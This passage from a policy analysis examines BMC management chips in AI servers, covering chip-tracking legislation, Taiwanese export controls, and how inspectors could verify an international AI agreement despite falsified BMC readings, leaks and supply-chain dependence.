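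| Location checks by "ping" | A timed exchange between the chip and a trusted server | Could pass messages on, but the GPU has to answer |
| Other methods the Commerce Department accepts | Not specified | Possible |

In a ping check, a server at a known place sends a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the device is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable, because the signal had to go there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

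The check locates whatever device holds the secret key that signs the reply. If the BMC held the key, the check would locate the server's main board, and a smuggler could evade it by moving the GPUs to another server. This is a good reason to put the key in the GPU, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a ping option in which the GPU signals its own location. A check based on the BMC would work better against people who smuggle complete servers. None of the mechanisms named in the draft depends on the BMC, although the last row of the table would let the Commerce Department accept one that did.

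Accounts differ on whether chip makers think the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

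Supporters also reject the comparison with a backdoor. The CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the bill, and its paper *The Chip Security Act* says the text explicitly forbids kill switches. But the sentence it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That prevents officials from using the bill to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a company from adding one, so a Chinese buyer would have reason to find the assurance incomplete.

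Rehman (2026), a blogger who supports tighter checks, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. Rehman points out that the March 2026 version allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, instead of random ones. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and any one of the listed mechanisms would satisfy it.

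The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a Supermicro co-founder for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, a case unrelated to the implants alleged in 2018. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the bill history in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records 42 votes to none.

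By July, sponsors expected to attach the Chip Security Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) lists two companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which deal with sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed the package, and the Chip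 Security Act was not law.

NVIDIA has begun tracking chips without waiting for Congress. On 30 November it said it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Customers know about this software, unlike the hidden function that the Chinese regulator alleged. But it will still make Chinese officials harder to persuade that NVIDIA's products don't send information to the US government.

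### Taiwanese export rules and the absence of ASPEED

Taiwan's government has the most direct legal power over ASPEED's exports. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them with controlled goods. The rule was not aimed at BMC chips, and it probably costs ASPEED little because Huawei has its own controllers.

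In September 2025, Taiwan also threatened a whole country's chip supply. During a dispute over the status of its office in South Africa, it announced that exporters would need permission to send chips there, then suspended the measure within days. For a state that relies on Taiwanese BMCs, this is a more realistic warning about leverage than the alleged implants, because the Taiwanese government announced the measure openly and had the legal power to enforce it.

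None of the complaints, orders and bills described here names ASPEED. The US government's vulnerability database names it in the entry for the 2019 debug-bridge flaw, which affects two chips, but the entry makes no accusation against the company. The Chinese association didn't use this flaw against Intel, although some of Intel's server boards have ASPEED chips.

Politics may be part of the reason. Washington has little cause to single out a Taiwanese company that supplies much of US industry. Chinese officials would find it awkward to object to ASPEED as a foreign supplier, because Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China. The association criticised Intel for listing Taiwan beside China in its financial reports. Chinese officials could still object to ASPEED's chips on technical grounds, or to the influence that Taiwan's government and the United States have over the company.

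## Using AI servers with a common management chip in an agreement between rival states

Two rival states might agree not to train AI models above a certain size and to let each other check their data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) studies this problem with the United States and China as its example. Inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are and what they are being used for. A state could split a forbidden training run across many sites, so Scher and Thiergart think even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 AI chips, may need monitoring.

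Many servers on both sides may have a BMC chip from ASPEED, although nobody has published a count for China. The BMC is useful in one respect as a source of evidence, because it can provide data about a server without relying on the host, but the state under inspection controls the BMC.

### What inspectors might want from a BMC

Inspectors would start with an inventory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that they record the chips' identifiers and compare them with what the state has declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar check for export controls, in which inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and review the site's equipment databases. In a video inspection, staff would also show the system's dashboards. These often get their data from BMCs, so inspectors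 may end up relying on BMCs without realising it.

Serial numbers are easy to fake. According to the March 2026 indictment in the Supermicro case, the defendants put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers. A query to the BMC would expose a replica with no working electronics, but not a board whose BMC ran altered firmware that reported eight GPUs when none were installed.

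Avellar and Grunewald consider cryptographic attestation by a powered-on chip a stronger check. The inspector sends a random number, and the GPU signs it with a key that only that GPU holds. A BMC could relay these messages but couldn't forge the signature. However, it could forward the number to a GPU in another building, so the signature shows that the GPU exists but not that it is in this server. Inspectors would also have to time the reply or watch the network.

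Inspectors would also want to know which firmware each BMC runs. A version number is weak evidence because the firmware supplies it, and the iLOBleed implant faked an upgrade by reporting a false one. A digest of the firmware is better evidence, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that firmware helps measure itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. To rule this out, inspectors might have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds the first-stage boot loader. They also need a correct digest for comparison. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors don't trust the designer's digest, the two states could produce one together by emulating a start-up with approved firmware.

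Power readings could show how hard the servers are working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what four dense H100 racks draw. BMCs already measure each server's power, so their readings could show which machines were busy at the same time. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

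### False readings and leaks

A state that wanted to hide a training run could alter the BMC firmware in its servers so that busy machines appeared idle. It would not need ASPEED's help, because the server maker holds the keys that sign the firmware, and the state could order a domestic maker to sign the altered version. Buying the chip from a third country therefore gives inspectors little protection against false readings.

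Inspectors could check the BMCs' power readings against a meter on the building's electricity supply. If a site's servers drew 20 megawatts and a tenth of them reported no load, the BMCs' total would be 2 megawatts too low. The meter would also count power used for cooling and lost in conversion, and uncertainty about those amounts might hide a small deception.

The state under inspection has the opposite worry, that its rival will learn or control too much. A BMC login would give inspectors some control over the servers, and the rival's intelligence service the access needed to exploit most of the flaws in Moore's audit. A cautious state would export a file of readings instead, but inspectors would then have to trust that nobody had edited it.

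*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that readings of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can leak data even when the GPU encrypts its work. Averages over longer periods don't carry the same risk, but they still let inspectors estimate how much computing took place. An agreement could limit inspectors to such averages, but a compromised BMC might secretly send finer readings to someone else.

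An intruder could also use a BMC to send a stolen model out of the data center. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for a management port, a terabyte of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would take about 2.2 hours to send. The intruder would first have to get the weights to the BMC, which may be slower or impossible. In 2025, NVIDIA's "confidential computing" mode, which encrypts a GPU's work, blocked other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly.

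*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires states to power off AI hardware when inspectors can't be confident about its use, and to let inspectors keep verifying that it stays off. The servers would have to be disconnected from the mains, because a BMC on standby power could restart them.

### What the verification literature leaves out

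Researchers have written a lot about checking AI chips but very little about the BMCs beside them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to tamper-proof cameras. The proposals include those by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. None of the categories is for BMCs.

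The general principles in these works do apply to BMCs. Harack and colleagues advise inspectors to assume that any hardware near the computing or networking equipment could be used in an attack. They also argue that a claim about a digital system can be trusted only as far as every layer beneath it can. They list processors, AI chips and network hardware among those layers, and a BMC would fall under "associated components".

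Baker and colleagues describe how to secure each layer of a system, from the hardware through the firmware and operating system to the inspectors' own programs. Their scheme has no separate entry for the BMC, although the BMC has its own processor, firmware and operating system. Inspectors would therefore have to apply most of the scheme twice to each server, once for the host and once for the BMC.

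The supply-chain discussion is more useful. Scher and Thiergart discuss AI chips, but Baker and colleagues consider the case where inspectors trust neither the manufacturer nor the designer of a chip. The inspectors would then have to check that the finished chip matches its design and that the design has no backdoor. They would also need a way to revoke keys, because designers can normally sign firmware updates.

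Few papers discuss the BMC's role in such an agreement. The clearest exception is *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to AI servers. This secure chip would monitor the AI chips and certify that they have followed agreed rules. The paper considers putting it in place of the BMC, which is easier to replace than most parts, matters less to the AI chips' performance and already receives power readings. The main objection is that a processor there wouldn't be on the route that the AI chips' data takes, so an attacker could more easily feed it false information. The paper prefers modifying the network card, which the data has to pass through.

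Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a management card might be able to read the AI chips' memory. This access would make the card much more useful for monitoring, but also for spying if someone compromised it.

### Six remedies compared

The table compares six ways to deal with a common BMC chip, according to which of the four dependences each one removes.

| Remedy | Supply | Common design flaw | Shared firmware | Leverage |
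|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the common chip | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Use national chips | Removed if the state also makes the chips at home | No longer common to both states | Remains if both use the same code | Foreign leverage removed only if design, manufacture and firmware are all domestic |
| Swap the management card | Reduced if several companies make cards | Removed from that card if its chip is different | Removed from that card if its code is different | Passes to the new card's suppliers |
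| Cut off the management network | Remains | Harder to exploit from outside | Harder to exploit from outside | Remote commands blocked, embargoes not |
| Add an independent monitor | Remains | Remains, but false readings are easier to detect | Remains, but false readings are easier to detect | Remains, but secret use is easier to detect |
| Inspect chips jointly | Remains | Found only if inspectors examine the design | Remains unless they also examine the code | Altered chips may be found, embargoes remain |

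**Accepting the common chip** costs nothing and lets the agreement start at once. This is reasonable if inspectors don't use the BMC as evidence and both states are already willing to run their most sensitive work on these servers.

Domestically designed management chips suit a state whose main concern is secrecy. China could use HiSilicon's, and the United States has HPE's and Axiado's, though an American design may still depend on a foreign factory. If both states used OpenBMC, their systems would be less separate than they expected. National chips would also make BMC data weaker evidence, because each state would be reading data from a chip that the other had designed.

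**Swapping the card** has become practical because some servers now have the BMC on a removable module instead of the main board. NVIDIA's MGX specifications use such a module, as does the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), an industry standard for management cards. In 2025, ServeTheHome saw an AST2700 on a DC-SCM card from the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's NVL72 rack uses DC-SCM's electrical connections with a slightly smaller card.

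A state could buy foreign servers and fit its own cards, or the two states could agree on one card for both to use. Changing the card is quick once somebody has adapted the new card's firmware to each board. The new card would replace only some of the controllers. In the 72-GPU rack described earlier, changing the main BMC in all 18 compute trays would leave 63 of the 81 listed controllers in place.

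**Cutting off the management network** stops anyone outside the building from reaching the BMCs, while administrators inside still can. This blocks an intruder who has a stolen password or knows of a hidden key. Unplugging the dedicated cable isn't enough on boards where the BMC can use the host's network card. A compromised BMC might also pass data to the host, which would send it out with the ordinary traffic.

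Harack and colleagues discuss a stricter version, an air gap, in which a data centre has no electronic connection to the outside and couriers carry encrypted files in and out. They warn that this is much harder than it sounds, because every device in the building must be unable to transmit. They also consider it unclear how inspectors could reliably verify what happens there.

**An independent monitor** measures the servers without relying on their BMCs. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors and network taps that the inspecting state could help design and check. Inspectors might need one sensor for every AI chip to keep errors small, but one per rack would be enough if they could accept larger errors. At 72 GPUs to a rack, monitoring 100,000 GPUs would take 100,000 sensors with one per chip, or 1,389 with one per rack.

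*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world with a system designed to work without a processor that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which each state installs its own device on the link and both devices record a digest of the traffic. If the digests differ, one device is faulty or rigged to misreport, and a third device from a neutral party could help identify which. The management network would need the same monitoring, since data could otherwise leave through it unrecorded.

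**Joint inspection** could be easier for a BMC than for a GPU. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors can reliably image simple chips made with much older processes. The AST2600, reportedly a 28-nanometre chip, falls between the two, and no published study has tested how completely inspectors could check it. The 12-nanometre AST2700 will be harder to inspect.

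BMC chips are cheap enough to destroy. At US$40 each, the high estimate used earlier, 299 would cost about US$12,000, although the laboratory work would cost far more. The bigger obstacle is that inspectors need a trusted design to compare the chips with. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want their own devices to be fully open source for this reason. ASPEED would have to show both governments its design, including the private ROM program that starts secure boot.

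Of the six, the independent monitor helps the agreement itself most, because inspectors no longer have to trust the BMC's reports. It doesn't help with supply. It also can't stop every leak, so a state with sensitive work on its servers would probably also want to cut off the management network.

### When 299 inspections are enough

Inspectors can't take apart every board, but a random sample can reveal a great deal. Suppose a state has altered 1% of its boards. The chance that a randomly chosen board is unaltered is 0.99, and the chance that *n* such boards are all unaltered is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is the altered share, the chance of finding at least one altered board is therefore:

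1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 299, this comes to 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The next table uses the earlier figure of 98,619 controllers for 100,000 GPUs.

| Boards altered | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One board out of 98,619 | 93,689 |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered board they examine. If they miss half, the 1% case needs 598 inspections instead of 299.

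Sampling works well against a state that falsifies its own readings, unless the state restores the genuine firmware before the inspectors arrive, which it could do because it has the boards. To hide a training run on a tenth of its servers, the state would have to alter about a tenth of its BMCs, and 29 inspections would probably find one if the altered firmware were still in place.

Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for AI chips could avoid this problem. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Removable management cards would suit this scheme because they are cheap and easy to replace. However, two days is long enough to rewrite a card's flash memory, so inspectors would need to seal the card or copy its contents as soon as they chose it. The owner would want to erase the card's passwords first, which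 could also destroy the evidence.

Sampling is much weaker against spying. Harack and colleagues point out that sampling fails when one altered part is enough to get inside a protected system. If a spy needs only one BMC on the management network and alters one board out of 98,619, inspecting 299 boards would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

Checking boards against the approved design cannot reveal a flaw that the designer built into every chip, because no board differs. In the formula, *p* is zero, so the chance of finding a difference is zero for any number of inspections. If inspectors had compared 299 AST2500s in 2018, all of them would have matched, with the same open debug bridges. Inspectors have to study the design itself to find such a flaw, and examining one chip may be as useful for that as examining 299.

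In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would therefore combine sampling with other safeguards. If a factory secretly altered 1,000 devices and inspectors tested one in every 1,000 devices made there, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device. Aarne and Petrie would also place inspectors and cameras in the factory, and would assign finished devices to customers at random so that nobody could steer an altered batch to a particular buyer.

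### Could a Taiwanese chip be neutral?

A common chip designed by a third party gives neither state an obvious way to hide a weakness in it. One thorough study of the design would serve both states, and they could train inspectors and build test equipment for a single chip. Independent researchers have also examined ASPEED's chips for years, which they have not done for most national alternatives.

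Both states would also be exposed to the same flaws, so they might share an interest in fixing them. I would not put much weight on this, because the same flaw could pose a greater risk to one state than to the other.

 

A state that found a new flaw could secretly protect its own servers and use the flaw against its rival, so using a common chip would give an advantage to whichever state had the better hackers.

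For the United States and China, the larger problem is that Taiwan isn't neutral, since Beijing claims the island and Taiwan restricts sales to Huawei. Chinese officials would have to consider that Taiwan or the United States might press ASPEED to withhold chips or to add a hidden key that would be used only against China. Inspecting the chips could reduce the fear of a hidden key, but not the fear of being denied chips.

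American officials could have the reverse concern. If Beijing gained control of Taiwan, it would also gain influence over ASPEED and the foundry that makes its chips. Two states with no stake in Taiwan's status, such as India and Pakistan, might find the chip acceptable.

Aarne and Petrie suggest an arrangement for states that can't agree on a supplier. Each side provides its own security processor, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. In their illustrative figures, the cost of the security hardware rises from 5% to 10% of the total. Using this arrangement for BMCs would be risky, because either state could shut down the other's servers by changing its own chip's output. The risk is much smaller if the two chips only report readings, since a mismatch would then raise an alarm and leave the servers running.

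The two states could also design a new chip together and justify each choice to the other. Aarne and Petrie think this would make a hidden weakness much harder to insert. They name Caliptra among the open projects that could provide a starting point, but in the AST2700 Caliptra covers only the root of trust, and the rest of the chip is ASPEED's private design.

A joint chip would take years, and an agreement might be needed sooner. In the meantime, China could use its own BMCs and the United States could keep ASPEED's, provided that inspectors took their evidence from separate power meters, monitors on every network link and signed replies from the GPUs. Each state would still have to decide whether it trusted the BMCs in its own servers with its secrets.
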